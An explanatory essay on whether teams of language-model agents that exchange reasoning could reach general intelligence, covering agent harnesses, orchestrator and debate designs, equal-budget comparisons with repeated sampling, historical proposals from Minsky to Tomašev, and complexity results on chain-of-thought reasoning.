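# General intelligence from cooperating language-model agents: the argument and the evidence

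## Language models, chains of thought and agents that exchange them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Most people picture a single model reaching AGI, but some researchers think a group of language-model programs might reach it first, before any member has general ability on its own. The programs would reason in writing, read one another's reasoning and continue until they finished a task. The idea depends on how language models produce text, what limits a model working alone, and what models pass to one another when they share a task.

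As a working definition, general intelligence means ability at or above a stated human level across nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on which level and which tasks, and a system could match a typical adult long before it matched a specialist in every field. The definition doesn't require a single model to have all this ability, so a team of models, together with the software that connects them, can also be tested against it.

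### A single answer and a chain of thought

Software cuts text into pieces called tokens before a language model reads it. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. Companies charge for each token the model reads or writes, so token counts roughly measure computing cost.

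Each run passes the text through a fixed stack of layers, so the model gets the same number of consecutive steps before it chooses its next token, however hard the question is. If it is asked for only the product of two four-digit numbers, it must work out the leading digit, which can depend on carries from all the others, before it has written anything down. If it writes out the partial products first, each run has only a small calculation to do, and later runs can read the earlier results. This intermediate writing is called a chain of thought. It gives the model more consecutive steps and a place to store intermediate results. Developers now train models to write long chains before answering, and many commercial models have an "effort" setting that lengthens or shortens them. But the chain is an incomplete record of the computation. Researchers have found cases where models omitted things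 that demonstrably changed the answer, and an agent that reads another's chain gets only what the other wrote down.

A debugging example shows how a chain of thought can improve a model's guess. OpenAI's *Subagents*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, uses the case of a web application whose settings window fails to save. Suppose the cause, which nobody knows yet, is that the page sends the user's choice to the server as `theme` while the server expects `colour_theme`. A model that has seen only the complaint and must answer at once will name a common fault, perhaps a Save button with no code behind it. With a chain of thought, it can make a better guess without looking at any files. It can reason that the button does something, because the window closes when the user clicks, and that the new value probably never reached the database, because the old one comes back after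 a reload. The fault then lies somewhere between the page and the server.

### Tools, loops and the context window

A model needs tools to look at files. Anthropic's 2025 engineering account, *How we built our multi-agent research system*, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model writes a command in an agreed format. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs the command and pastes the result into the text, which the model reads before continuing. In the settings case, an agent would start the application, click Save, find in the log that the server rejected an unknown field, search the code for that field, change one line and click Save again. If it started with the bad guess about the button, it would lose a turn or two of the loop before seeing from the log that the guess was wrong.

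Everything the agent reads and writes accumulates in one text, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The monitoring company Datadog reports in *State of AI Engineering* that the context windows of leading models grew in two years from 128,000 tokens to as many as two million, and concludes that their size no longer limits most users.

Problems start well before the context window is full. A companion page in OpenAI's Codex documentation, also titled *Subagents*, distinguishes context pollution, where logs and error dumps bury the useful information, from context rot, where performance falls as the conversation fills with less relevant detail. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) saw context rot when agents had to rebuild existing programs in runs of up to 20 hours of agent time. As its conversation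 grew, a single agent kept making small edits to the same code with little improvement. The researchers then compared a session that resumed its old conversation with a chain of sessions that each started with an empty one. The fresh sessions made faster early progress on all three tasks, with both generations of model. Three tasks is a small sample, but the comparison suggests that the long conversation itself is part of the problem. It also means that simply restarting an agent can provide some of the benefits people hope to get from a team.

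Harnesses have other ways around the limit. The lead agent in Anthropic's research system saves its plan to external memory at the start, because the plan could be lost when the harness cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens.

### What passes between agents

A team instead gives the noisy part of the work to another agent with its own context window. OpenAI splits the settings repair among three helpers. The first controls a browser and is instructed to reproduce the fault, record the exact steps and leave the application's code alone. The second, which can only read files, traces the code that controls the failing window. The third then makes "the smallest defensible change".

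The agents exchange short messages. In the invented case, the main agent might write to the browser helper: "The settings window does not save. Reproduce it and report the steps, the console output and the network traffic. Do not edit code." The helper might reply in three lines that clicking Save sends a request with the field `theme`, the server responds that the field is unrecognised, and the window closes anyway. The file reader returns two file names, two line numbers and a note that the server expects `colour_theme`. The main agent uses both reports to instruct the fixer to rename the field in the page's request, change nothing else and confirm that the choice survives a reload.

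Only the browser helper reads the raw console output, which might run to thousands of lines. This keeps the output out of the other agents' context windows, but they also miss whatever the helper's report leaves out, because they communicate only through text. Anthropic's engineers saw this problem early on, when a lead agent sent out instructions as brief as "research the semiconductor shortage". One helper studied the car-chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

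Agents often pass each other only their conclusions, without the reasoning behind them. In the debate experiments of *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), each debater is instructed to think step by step "in private" and output only the final answer, so the critic judges that answer without seeing the reasoning. The debate procedure in *ARLArena* (2026) instead puts every agent's reasoning from the previous round into the next prompt. Both procedures are called debate, but only the second directly tests a hypothesis about agents that read one another's chains of thought.

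### Common arrangements

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists six recurring ways to organise a team of agents and notes that commercial systems typically combine two or three. Most of the evidence concerns four arrangements, the simplest of which barely counts as a team.

In independent sampling with a vote, five copies of a model each diagnose the settings fault without seeing the others' work, and the most common diagnosis wins. Voting needs answers that software can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. If the copies write five different patches to a program, no patch has a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that voting is also vulnerable to correlated errors when the voters share the same underlying model. If every copy tends to blame the Save button by mistake, the vote makes that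 wrong diagnosis look well supported.

Debate adds an exchange between agents. In the ARLArena version, an odd number of agents first answer independently, and the procedure stops if more than half agree. Otherwise, each agent receives the original question, the list of distinct answers and the reasoning from the last round, and either proposes a new answer or backs an existing one, for a limited number of rounds. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and Marco, 2026) surveyed such designs and found that researchers had settled on a narrow pattern by convention, without systematic comparison: every agent reads every other agent's message word for word, remembers little from earlier rounds, and votes at the end. Poor results for debate are therefore mostly evidence against this one design.

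The settings repair used an orchestrator with helpers. The orchestrator splits the task, hands out the parts, watches progress and decides when to stop. *InconLens* (2026) lists this centralised form among the most widely used in practice. Older systems fixed the roles and the order of work in advance. In current coding agents, the main agent decides during the run whether to start helpers and what to give them (Li, Li and colleagues, *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, 2026). Claude Code's main agent writes a script that schedules its helpers in stages. In Codex, the main agent keeps working and exchanges messages with its helpers. In Kimi Code, it launches a batch of helpers and waits for all of them to return. Li and colleagues followed one Kimi Code run in which the main agent divided the commands of a program for processing biological sequences among 20 helpers. It assumed it could wait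 up to two hours for them, but the whole task had a limit of 40 minutes. As a result, the main agent never combined or tested the parts, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

Peers with a shared board have no such bottleneck, at least in principle. The board is a database or forum where agents post partial results and pick up whatever they can add to. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a hybrid that has a lead agent but also lets teammates message each other directly. Each agent has a mailbox, which is a file that the others write to. A shared list marks every task as pending, in progress or completed, and the harness uses file locking to prevent two agents from claiming the same task. For a fault with no obvious cause, Anthropic suggests, as design advice rather than an experimental finding, that five teammates take rival theories and try to disprove one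 another's. Its reasoning is that a single agent tends to stop looking once it finds one plausible explanation.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a purer case, in which 45 agents with identical instructions, each on its own machine, shared a forum while they looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Anthropic's researchers still call true multi-agent systems "in their infancy". In their experience, agents cooperate efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a defined request and a defined reply, but have trouble dealing with long-lived equals.

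As of December 2026, the orchestrator with helpers is a standard feature of coding tools, while teams of peers remain rare outside experiments. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) pointed to several products that ran multiple copies of a model on one task. By March 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) described helper agents as "widely supported" in coding tools, and in October 2026 Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both ship the feature. At most settings, OpenAI's Codex starts helpers only when the user or the project's own instructions ask for them, and it delegates unprompted only at the top setting, Ultra. Anthropic's teams of peers are experimental and off by default. In Datadog's customer data, which run to March 2026, 59% of requests to agent applications involved a single service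 call. This suggests that most agents in business use were then still working alone, although the figure counts calls rather than agents and predates the newest products. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) lists several newer products that bring different people's agents into one shared space, such as a Slack channel or a group food order.

### More samples, more thinking, more agents

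Someone with extra computation can ask a model the same question many times, let one chain of thought run longer, or set up a team of agents. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) distinguishes these by what the model reads in each call. When it is asked the same question many times, it reads only the task in each call, and a fixed rule such as a vote combines the answers. When one chain runs longer, the model continues from its own earlier output in a single thread. In a team, the model reads text from another thread in at least one call. By this definition, adding one call in which the model reads five independent answers and picks the best is enough to make a team.

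Experimenters often compare a team with a single quick answer, but the two differ in all three respects at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused any improvement. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed data from Choi and colleagues (2025) covering 14 pairings of model and benchmark. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote over the five agents' answers from before the debate 74.7%. The extra samples had therefore produced the improvement, and the discussion lost part of it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also audited nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single pass and the study also reported a repeated-sampling baseline. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared or reversed against that baseline.

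A vote over five samples is itself a lenient comparison, because debaters also spend tokens on reading. Let *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, with each agent from the second round on reading the latest message of every other agent. If a prompt has *c* tokens and an answer *ℓ*, one independent sample costs *c* + *ℓ*, and the tokens of the whole debate would pay for

*KT* + (*T* − 1) *K* (*K* − 1) *r* samples, where *r* = *ℓ* / (*c* + *ℓ*).

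For five agents, two rounds, and prompts as long as answers, this comes to 10 + 10 = 20. A fair opponent for that debate is a vote over 20 samples. (The formula counts a token read like a token written, although providers usually charge less for reading.)

A team's lead over a single agent can also depend heavily on how long the single agent is allowed to think. Vals AI had the model GPT-6 Sol build 50 web applications. At medium effort, a single agent passed 77.6% of the tests, and a team passed 84.9% at two and a half times the cost. At maximum effort, the single agent passed 89.0% and cost 1.6 times as much as the medium-effort team. The costs were not matched, so these results don't show whether a team or more thinking is the better way to spend money.

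Two claims about teams therefore need separate tests. The equal-budget claim is that a team does better than one agent, or than independent samples, with the same amount of computation. The added-budget claim is that a team can use extra computation to get better results after one agent has stopped improving. Evidence against the equal-budget claim doesn't necessarily refute the added-budget claim, because a team that wastes half its tokens may still be the only way to make use of a budget a hundred times larger.

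## The proposals and the argument they share

Few people who have proposed building general intelligence from cooperating parts state which of these two claims they rely on. The proposals also differ widely in what counts as a part. In the oldest, each part is too simple to think, while in another each part is already as capable as a person. Several use only one language model, which works in a loop on its own earlier output.

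### Small parts and specialised services

*The Society of Mind* (Minsky, 1986) explains the human mind as a large collection of small processes called agents. Each agent does something so simple that it needs no thought, and intelligence comes from the way the agents are joined. The idea grew out of a robot that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert built with their students at MIT in the late 1960s to copy structures of children's building blocks. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) recounts that the robot needed hundreds of little programs with names like Move, See and Grasp, and that no single method worked well by itself. The robot could rarely identify a block's shape from the camera image alone, so it also had to use knowledge about which objects were likely to be there.

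Minsky's agents have little in common with language-model agents beyond the name. Singh describes them as roughly the size of a subroutine, each with its own way of representing things. Minsky and Papert thought them too simple to understand most other agents' languages, so in the theory they communicate indirectly, largely by switching one another on and off. Language-model agents are general-purpose and can all read English. Minsky's theory is therefore a precursor mainly in its claim that a whole can be intelligent when none of its parts is. He offered it as a theory of minds, and Singh notes that few people have tried to implement much of it.

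Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, applied a similar idea to the AI industry under the name Comprehensive AI Services. He pictured a growing collection of services, such as translation or engineering design, each performed by a system built for that job. Some services would coordinate others, and some would develop a new service whenever no existing one could do a task. He argued that a collection able to extend itself in this way would already be general artificial intelligence, even if no single agent in it could do everything the collection could.

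His main reason was specialisation. He argued that organic chemistry, financial management and mechanical engineering overlap so little that people learn and practise them separately, and that putting all three into one system would only reproduce the same divisions out of sight. He also pointed to a translation network whose components came to specialise in different parts of the work during training. Because that network was a single system trained as a whole, it is evidence that dividing the work helps, but not that separate agents are the best way to divide it.

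In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, a 2023 review of his own report, Drexler wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems, whereas one general model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that language models undercut "significantly (but not decisively)" his argument that a single general system would be needlessly complex. He still saw developers adapting general models to narrow roles, because specialised versions cost less and behave more reliably.

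### Loops around one model

Gao's *Building AGI Using Language Models* (2020) proposed a system with only one model. OpenAI's GPT-3, then new, had no memory of past conversations and pursued no goals, but it had learned a good deal about the world from text. The system would draw on that knowledge by asking the model questions in a loop.

Suppose the goal is to acquire paper clips. Software prompts the model to list what it could do in its present situation and predict what would happen after each action, including how many paper clips would result. Monte Carlo tree search, a standard search procedure, follows many of these imagined sequences to estimate how good each first action is. The model breaks the chosen action into smaller goals, and finally into commands or keystrokes. It also writes and prunes a text summary that serves as its memory. Gao called this a thought experiment because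 GPT-3 was too poor at predicting the results of actions. Gao said the biggest assumption was that larger models would predict much better.

In spring 2023 two popular programs, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, implemented simpler loops. Herd (2023) describes AutoGPT in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. The user enters a goal, and a scripted prompt has the model divide it into sub-goals. Each sub-goal leads to an action such as a web search. In a separate call, the program asks the model whether it has completed the sub-goal, then tries again or moves on. It also saves text from earlier steps and pastes whatever resembles the current situation into the prompt. BabyAGI keeps a list of tasks and, after finishing each one, has the model add new tasks and reorder the list.

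Herd, who had spent about 20 years studying how the brain directs its own thinking, called these systems language model cognitive architectures. In Herd's view, a language model resembles a person with excellent automatic language but no ability to set goals, stop and think, or recall past events. In an ordinary chat, the user makes up for this by judging each answer and deciding what to ask next. In the loop, the program does this instead. Herd expected the added abilities to reinforce one another. For example, if an agent fails to order a hairbrush online, its memory of earlier orders helps most once it has worked out which part of the task went wrong. Herd also allowed that larger models might overtake this approach.

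The early programs performed poorly. AutoGPT often got stuck repeating itself, strayed from its goal and wrote faulty code. Herd thought simple additions might fix much of this, such as asking the model whether the recent past seemed repetitive.

Neither program led directly to general intelligence. BabyAGI's author has since archived the original, and AutoGPT's developers turned theirs into a platform for building automated workflows. But today's coding agents still use the same loop. They are more successful, probably in large part because developers now train models to reason at length before they act, and because agents can often test their work against something outside the model. AutoGPT asked the model whether a sub-goal was complete, whereas an agent repairing the settings window can click Save and read the server's log.

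The philosopher Cameron Buckner gives a different reason for building a larger system around a language model. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* he argues that a language model alone is not an agent. It has learned from the writing of millions of people, so it has no single point of view, and it lacks lasting goals and memories. If a user deletes an insult from the conversation, the model's apparent anger disappears too. Buckner proposes that the model should do for a larger system what inner speech does for people. He draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought that children talk to themselves to solve problems and that this talk later becomes silent. For example, a child learning to tie a shoe can use a rhyme to remember the steps and stay on task.

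In a machine, the language model's text would coordinate components for vision, movement and memory. One of Buckner's examples is Inner Monologue, a robot system from Google. One component describes the scene in words, the language model writes a goal and a next step, and another component reports whether the step succeeded. When researchers made a block too heavy to lift and hinted at the reason for the failure, the model proposed finding a lighter one.

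Buckner does not claim that inner speech is essential to reasoning. In one set of experiments, people who report almost no inner speech did worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but not noticeably worse at switching between tasks. He also discusses research in which models were trained to produce rows of meaningless dots before answering. The models got 94% to 100% of answers right on two sets of artificial problems that they could not solve without the dots. Some of the benefit of a chain of thought may therefore come from the extra computation behind each token, whatever the words are, and another agent cannot get that part of the benefit by reading them.

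### Groups of models

*Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (Zhuge, Liu and colleagues, 2023) combined Minsky's idea with a more recent one from Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author. Schmidhuber argued in 2015 that a neural network might learn to query another network more easily than it could learn a whole task from scratch. The models in the 2023 systems query each other in ordinary language, so designers can add or replace a model without changing how the others communicate.

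The researchers built groups of up to 129 members. One group of five answered multiple-choice questions about images. A language model posed a smaller question, three vision models answered it, and the language model used their answers to ask the next one. After a fixed number of rounds, a second language model read a summary and chose an answer. The group got 67.42% right, against 60.3% for the best individual model in the comparison, and its accuracy rose as the number of vision models increased from one to three. A version in which the members saw one another's answers and voted did worse. Zhuge and colleagues suspected that the vision models understood language too poorly to help with the final decision. In another experiment, three critics suggested changes to a 3D object, and rounds after the second brought no significant improvement. The largest group wrote prompts for an image generator,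 and 50 critics voted on proposals from 26 "artists". The researchers found the pictures more artistic, but they judged only a handful of examples.

These experiments are good evidence that models with different kinds of input can combine their information through text. They don't test the equal-budget claim, because five models exchanging messages for several rounds use more computation than one model answering alone. The group's advantage also depended on its language models being unable to process images. Leading models now take images directly, so a group can add less on this kind of task.

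Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, considered collectives of much more capable members, assuming that each is already generally intelligent and that they are all fairly alike, perhaps copies of a single system. Anyone who had trained such a system would want to copy it to get more work done, and copies that produced new knowledge would gain by sharing it. Ngo compared this with human history, in which millions of people building on one another's knowledge were able to take over the world from the chimpanzees, though no individual was intelligent enough to do it alone.

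Ngo thought that a collective uses its resources less efficiently than a single mind. On this view, a person with a brain twice the usual size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together, because the parts of a brain have developed to fit one another. A collective is more flexible, though, because its members can change how they work together far more easily than anyone can redesign a brain.

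*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) again considers agents that are not generally intelligent on their own. Its patchwork AGI hypothesis is that general ability may first appear in a group of such agents. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, present it mainly as a safety warning. Most methods for testing and aligning AI assume a single system, so a developer could check every agent and miss what the group can do. They support the hypothesis with arguments from existing trends and ran no experiments.

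They begin with the unevenness of AI abilities. A model can reason like a doctoral student on a hard problem and then fail an easy one, and the software around each agent specialises it further. In their example of a financial report, an orchestrator asks one agent to find news and company filings, a second to extract the figures and a third to run code that analyses the trends, and then writes the summary itself. No member can produce the report alone, but only because each has a different tool. A single agent with a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code could attempt the whole job, so the example shows how a group can have an ability its members lack but doesn't show that the job needs a group.

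Tomašev and colleagues also point out that most models could not yet handle software tasks that take people three hours or more. As of December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anyone defending the hypothesis today would have to argue that groups are staying ahead of single agents as single agents handle longer tasks.

Their economic argument depends less on the limits of single models. The strongest model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Demand then produces many specialised agents, along with software that sends each job to a suitable one. Shared standards make the network cheaper to build. These include the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to each other. Tomašev and colleagues expect the cost of connecting agents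 to affect the timing. The network will remain sparse if that cost stays high, but if it falls close to zero, the network could grow faster than its safeguards, and a better orchestrator could suddenly make an existing network far more capable.

They add that software agents should be easier to coordinate than people. Agents can exchange information very quickly, they may be copies of one model, and one coordinator can in principle deal with every member directly, without layers of managers. The researchers conclude from this that collective intelligence "may scale" with the number of agents and how much they interact, given enough computation. But using copies of one model is in tension with their first argument, because copies share the model's weaknesses as well as its aims, and so lack much of the variety in skills that a patchwork depends on.

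Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make the broadest claim in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, that intelligence has always been social. In their account, each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new way of combining minds. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member understood. For example, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not know what the system did for the economy. They expect AI to continue the series through large mixed societies of people and agents, and think the idea of one gigantic mind improving itself is "almost certainly wrong".

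They also describe how such a society might tackle a hard problem. An agent makes copies of itself, gives each a part of the problem and recombines the results. A copy that gets stuck can start a group of its own, and each group dissolves when its part is done. Evans and colleagues consider disagreement within these groups useful, and cite their own finding that the reasoning of a single model already resembles a conversation.

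The argument's weak point is its comparison with human history. That history is strong evidence that a group can do more than any of its members, but weak evidence that a group is the best way to use a fixed amount of computation. People had to cooperate to solve larger problems because nobody could enlarge a human brain or run it for a thousand years, whereas developers can train a larger model or let one run for longer. Ngo started from the same history and still judged one large mind to be the better use of resources.

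### The argument in five premises

None of these authors sets out the whole argument step by step. What the proposals for groups have in common can be reconstructed as five premises:

1. Hard tasks can be split into reasoning steps that existing models can do.
2. Agents gain by reading one another's reasoning.
3. A team can catch errors faster than they build up.
4. The gain lasts as single models improve.
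5. Success of this kind, if it is broad enough, is general intelligence.

Together, the first three premises imply that a team can complete tasks that none of its members could complete alone. The first premise appears in nearly every proposal, as sub-goals in Gao, narrower services in Drexler, and self-copying agents in Evans and colleagues. It is also the central assumption of factored cognition, a line of research associated with Paul Christiano.

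The proposals offer much less on the third. Gao's design relies on the model's own predictions, and AutoGPT relied on the model's assessment of its own work. In the agent economy that Tomašev and colleagues describe, verification is one of the main jobs left to people. That may be sensible, but a team of agents that needs people to find its mistakes can work only as fast as those people can check its work.

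The fourth premise matters for timing. If it were false, a team could still be generally intelligent, but a single model might well get there first, and the patchwork hypothesis requires the team to be first. Better models also make better team members, so the hypothesis depends on whether a team keeps its lead over one agent built on the same model. Drexler conceded an early case in which a single system took over work that he had expected to need many.

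The fifth premise is partly a matter of definition. Drexler accepts it outright. Tomašev and colleagues propose testing whether a network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to meet a threshold for general intelligence. In a weaker sense, they would also count a network that hired people for narrow jobs, as long as the agents set the goals and coordinated the work. Evans and colleagues doubt that "human scale" has a clear meaning, because human intelligence is itself collective. If they are right, a definition based on human level must specify whether it means one person or an institution. Ngo does not need this premise, because each member of his collective is already generally intelligent.

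### Two versions of the second premise

How strong the second premise must be depends on which budget claim it supports. Let *S*(*B*) be the best result one agent can get from a budget of *B* tokens, and *T*(*B*) the result a team gets from the same budget.

- The equal-budget claim is that *T*(*B*) > *S*(*B*) at the budgets people would actually use, including those at which the single agent is still improving.
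- The added-budget claim is that for some budget *B*, *T*(*B*) is greater than *S*(*b*) for every *b*, however large.

Suppose one agent solves 60% of a set of tasks with a million tokens and does no better with more. A team solves 50% with a million tokens and 75% with 20 million. The equal-budget claim is false at a million tokens, but the added-budget claim is true. At 20 million tokens, the equal-budget claim is also true, because the single agent still solves only 60%.

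If many agents that never communicate also reach 75% with 20 million tokens, using a checker to pick out the correct answers, the extra attempts may explain the whole improvement. The added-budget claim therefore supports the second premise only if the team keeps improving after independent attempts have stopped improving, or reaches results that independent attempts cannot.

| Proposal | What passes between the parts | What it needs from the second premise |
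|---|---|---|
| Minsky | Simple signals | Neither version, since no part reads reasoning |
| Drexler | Requests and results | Neither version, since the gain comes from specialisation |
| Gao and Herd | One model's own earlier text | Neither version, only that one model can make use of a longer loop |
| Buckner | Text that coordinates other components | Neither version |
| Zhuge and colleagues | Questions and answers in ordinary language | Added-budget |
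| Ngo | Knowledge shared among similar agents | Added-budget |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Delegated tasks and their results | Added-budget for ability that grows with numbers; equal-budget, measured in money, for the economic argument |
| Evans and colleagues | Arguments and criticism | Added-budget for agents that copy themselves; equal-budget for the claim that societies are a better route than one large model |

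The economic argument for patchwork AGI could hold even if agents learned nothing from one another's reasoning. If a cheap specialist can do a job alone, sending the job there saves money without any discussion. Evans and colleagues' argument depends more on the discussion itself, because they maintain that reasoning models improve through an exchange between perspectives and not simply by "thinking longer". If they are right, a well-organised exchange should beat extra thinking on the same budget, which experiments can test directly. Ngo's collective could do worse than extra thinking in every such experiment and still do work that no single member could.

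## Whether hard problems can be split into small reasoning steps

Both budget claims assume the first premise, that hard tasks can be split into reasoning steps existing models can do. In one sense this is trivially true, because everything a computer does consists of tiny operations. It is doubtful when nobody knows which steps to take, or when each reasoner sees only part of the task.

### A tree of short-lived reasoners

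The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an extreme case in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). A man, Hugh, answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine too. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies. Christiano wanted a precise definition of a person's considered judgment that AI developers could aim for. The broader line of research, factored cognition, studies what a group can work out when each member sees very little of the problem.

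In the version that researchers usually discuss, each copy works only briefly. It sees the question it received and the answers to any questions it asks. Suppose a town council asks whether replacing its 2,000 street lamps with LEDs would pay for itself within five years. The first copy asks one copy what the replacement would cost and another how much the yearly electricity bill would fall. The copy working on the electricity bill then questions two more copies. One reads that an old lamp draws 150 watts, a new one draws 60, and both burn for 4,000 hours a year, and it answers that each replacement saves 360 kilowatt-hours a year. The other answers that the town pays €0.20 per kilowatt-hour. The copy that asked them multiplies 360 × 2,000 × 0.20 and reports a saving of €144,000 a year. The first copy, which has also been told that the work would cost €600,000, divides that cost by the yearly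 saving, gets 4.2 years and answers yes.

The copy that calculated the 360 kilowatt-hours was not told that a council was planning its budget, and did not need to be. But if the town switches off every second lamp for half the night and the question omits this, the tree gives the wrong answer even though every copy reasons correctly from the information it had. In that case, the average lamp burns for 3,000 hours, which lowers the saving to €108,000 and raises the payback time to 5.6 years.

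If each copy asks two questions, a tree of 20 levels contains about a million copies, so a lot of work can go into one answer. A reader of Christiano's post objected that the definition is circular and that many different machines, some of them weird, might satisfy it. A tree with a fixed number of levels avoids this, because the copies at the bottom have to answer without help.

### What a written chain adds

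There is a formal argument that small steps are enough for a single model if it writes them down. One example is the problem of finding the final order of five cups in a row after 1,000 swaps, each naming two positions. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, can perform only a fixed number of consecutive steps in a single pass through its layers, whether the list has ten swaps or 1,000. If it writes down the new order after every swap, each pass only has to apply one swap to the last order it wrote.

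Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the gain depends on the length of the chain. A chain that grows with the logarithm of the input's length, so that doubling the list adds only a fixed number of steps, helps little. The model can still solve only problems that an ordinary computer could solve with a tiny amount of memory, a class called L. A chain that grows in proportion to the input lets the model handle sequential problems such as the cups. According to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), if the chain's length can be any polynomial in the size of the input, such as its square or cube, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P. These are the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, and computer scientists treat P as a rough definition of what a computer can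 feasibly solve.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) comes closest to a proof of the first premise. It proves that with *T* written steps, a transformer can compute anything that a Boolean circuit of size *T* can. Such a circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines a few bits into one, for instance by outputting 1 only if all its inputs are 1. The model can write one gate's output per step, so however complicated the circuit is, each step only requires looking up the earlier outputs that the gate needs and combining them. In experiments, writing out steps greatly improved accuracy on shuffles like the cups, on repeated squaring and on evaluating circuits, especially for models with few layers.

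These theorems describe what a suitably built transformer could compute, but they don't guarantee that training will produce one. They also assume that a circuit for the problem already exists, and for many hard tasks, finding that circuit is most of the work.

### The assumptions after autumn 2026

The argument also needs the claim that a single pass can't solve such problems. Whether this has been proved or only conjectured depends on how precisely the model stores its numbers. It has been proved for models that store every number in a fixed number of bits. In a single pass, these models can only solve problems in a class called AC⁰, and mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits can't tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. This is the cup problem with two cups, where each entry in the list either swaps them or leaves them alone.

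Theorists often let the precision grow slowly with the length of the input, which makes the model stronger. A single pass then falls within TC⁰, whose circuits can also count. The argument that five cups are too many for a single pass then depends on TC⁰ being smaller than the class NC¹. The more general claim, that polynomial chains add power, depends on TC⁰ being smaller than P. The argument that logarithmic chains are weaker than polynomial ones depends on L being smaller than P. Most complexity theorists believe all three assumptions, but nobody has proved any of them.

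In October and November 2026, AI systems settled a series of old questions about computation, but not these. OpenAI proved that randomness adds no power to a computer with very little memory (L = BPL), which leaves open whether L equals P. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists that proof among OpenAI's theory papers, and none of the listed titles mentions a proof that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. OpenAI also refuted the exponential time hypothesis with a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a logic problem that probably lies outside P. The algorithm's running time is still far from polynomial, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP separates two classes of algebraic computation, but Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) concludes that it supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. P versus NP also remains open, and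 neither answer would by itself settle whether TC⁰ equals P.

So no one has proved or refuted the assumptions. If TC⁰ turned out to equal NC¹, we would lose the theoretical reason for thinking that tracking five cups requires a chain of reasoning steps, but a single pass might still need far more layers than any real model has.

### Several agents sharing one long input

A chain of reasoning steps comes from one model. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) instead analyses teams in which each agent holds an equal share of a long input and can send short messages to the others. It compares total computation, the number of messages, and the longest run of steps that must happen one after another, which roughly determines the waiting time.

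Their first result counts against the equal-budget claim. One agent can imitate any such team by taking each member's turn, using the same total computation up to a constant factor. Splitting the work can therefore save waiting time but little computation. The proof assumes that the single agent can hold all the text at once without losing accuracy, whereas real agents get less accurate as text accumulates. A constant factor can also make a large difference to the cost.

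How much waiting time a team saves depends on the task. For *w* agents, and ignoring constant factors, the costs are:

| Task | Waiting time | Messages | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one fact | Constant | Constant | *w* |
| Tracking a state through *N* changes | *N*/*w* + log *w* | *w* | *N* |
| Following a chain of *k* facts | *k* | *k* | *w* × *k* |

To find one fact in a text, each agent searches its own share, and the one that finds the fact reports back. The team can search a longer text than one agent could hold, with very few messages.

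The cups are a case of state tracking. With 1,024 swaps and 32 agents, each agent takes 32 consecutive swaps and works out their combined effect, for example that whatever stood first ends up third. It doesn't need to know how the cups were ordered before its first swap. Neighbouring agents then combine their results in pairs, and after five rounds one agent has the answer. This takes about 37 consecutive steps, compared with 1,024 for a single agent. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues proved that a team can't get this kind of speedup without communicating. If a fixed number of messages is enough for a task however many agents share it, one agent could do the task in a fixed number of steps.

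Extra agents don't speed up reasoning through a chain of facts. To answer "Who is the boss of the friend of George?", one agent has to find George's friend and share the name before another can look for the boss. In the worst case, every link requires a message, and the other agents wait for it.

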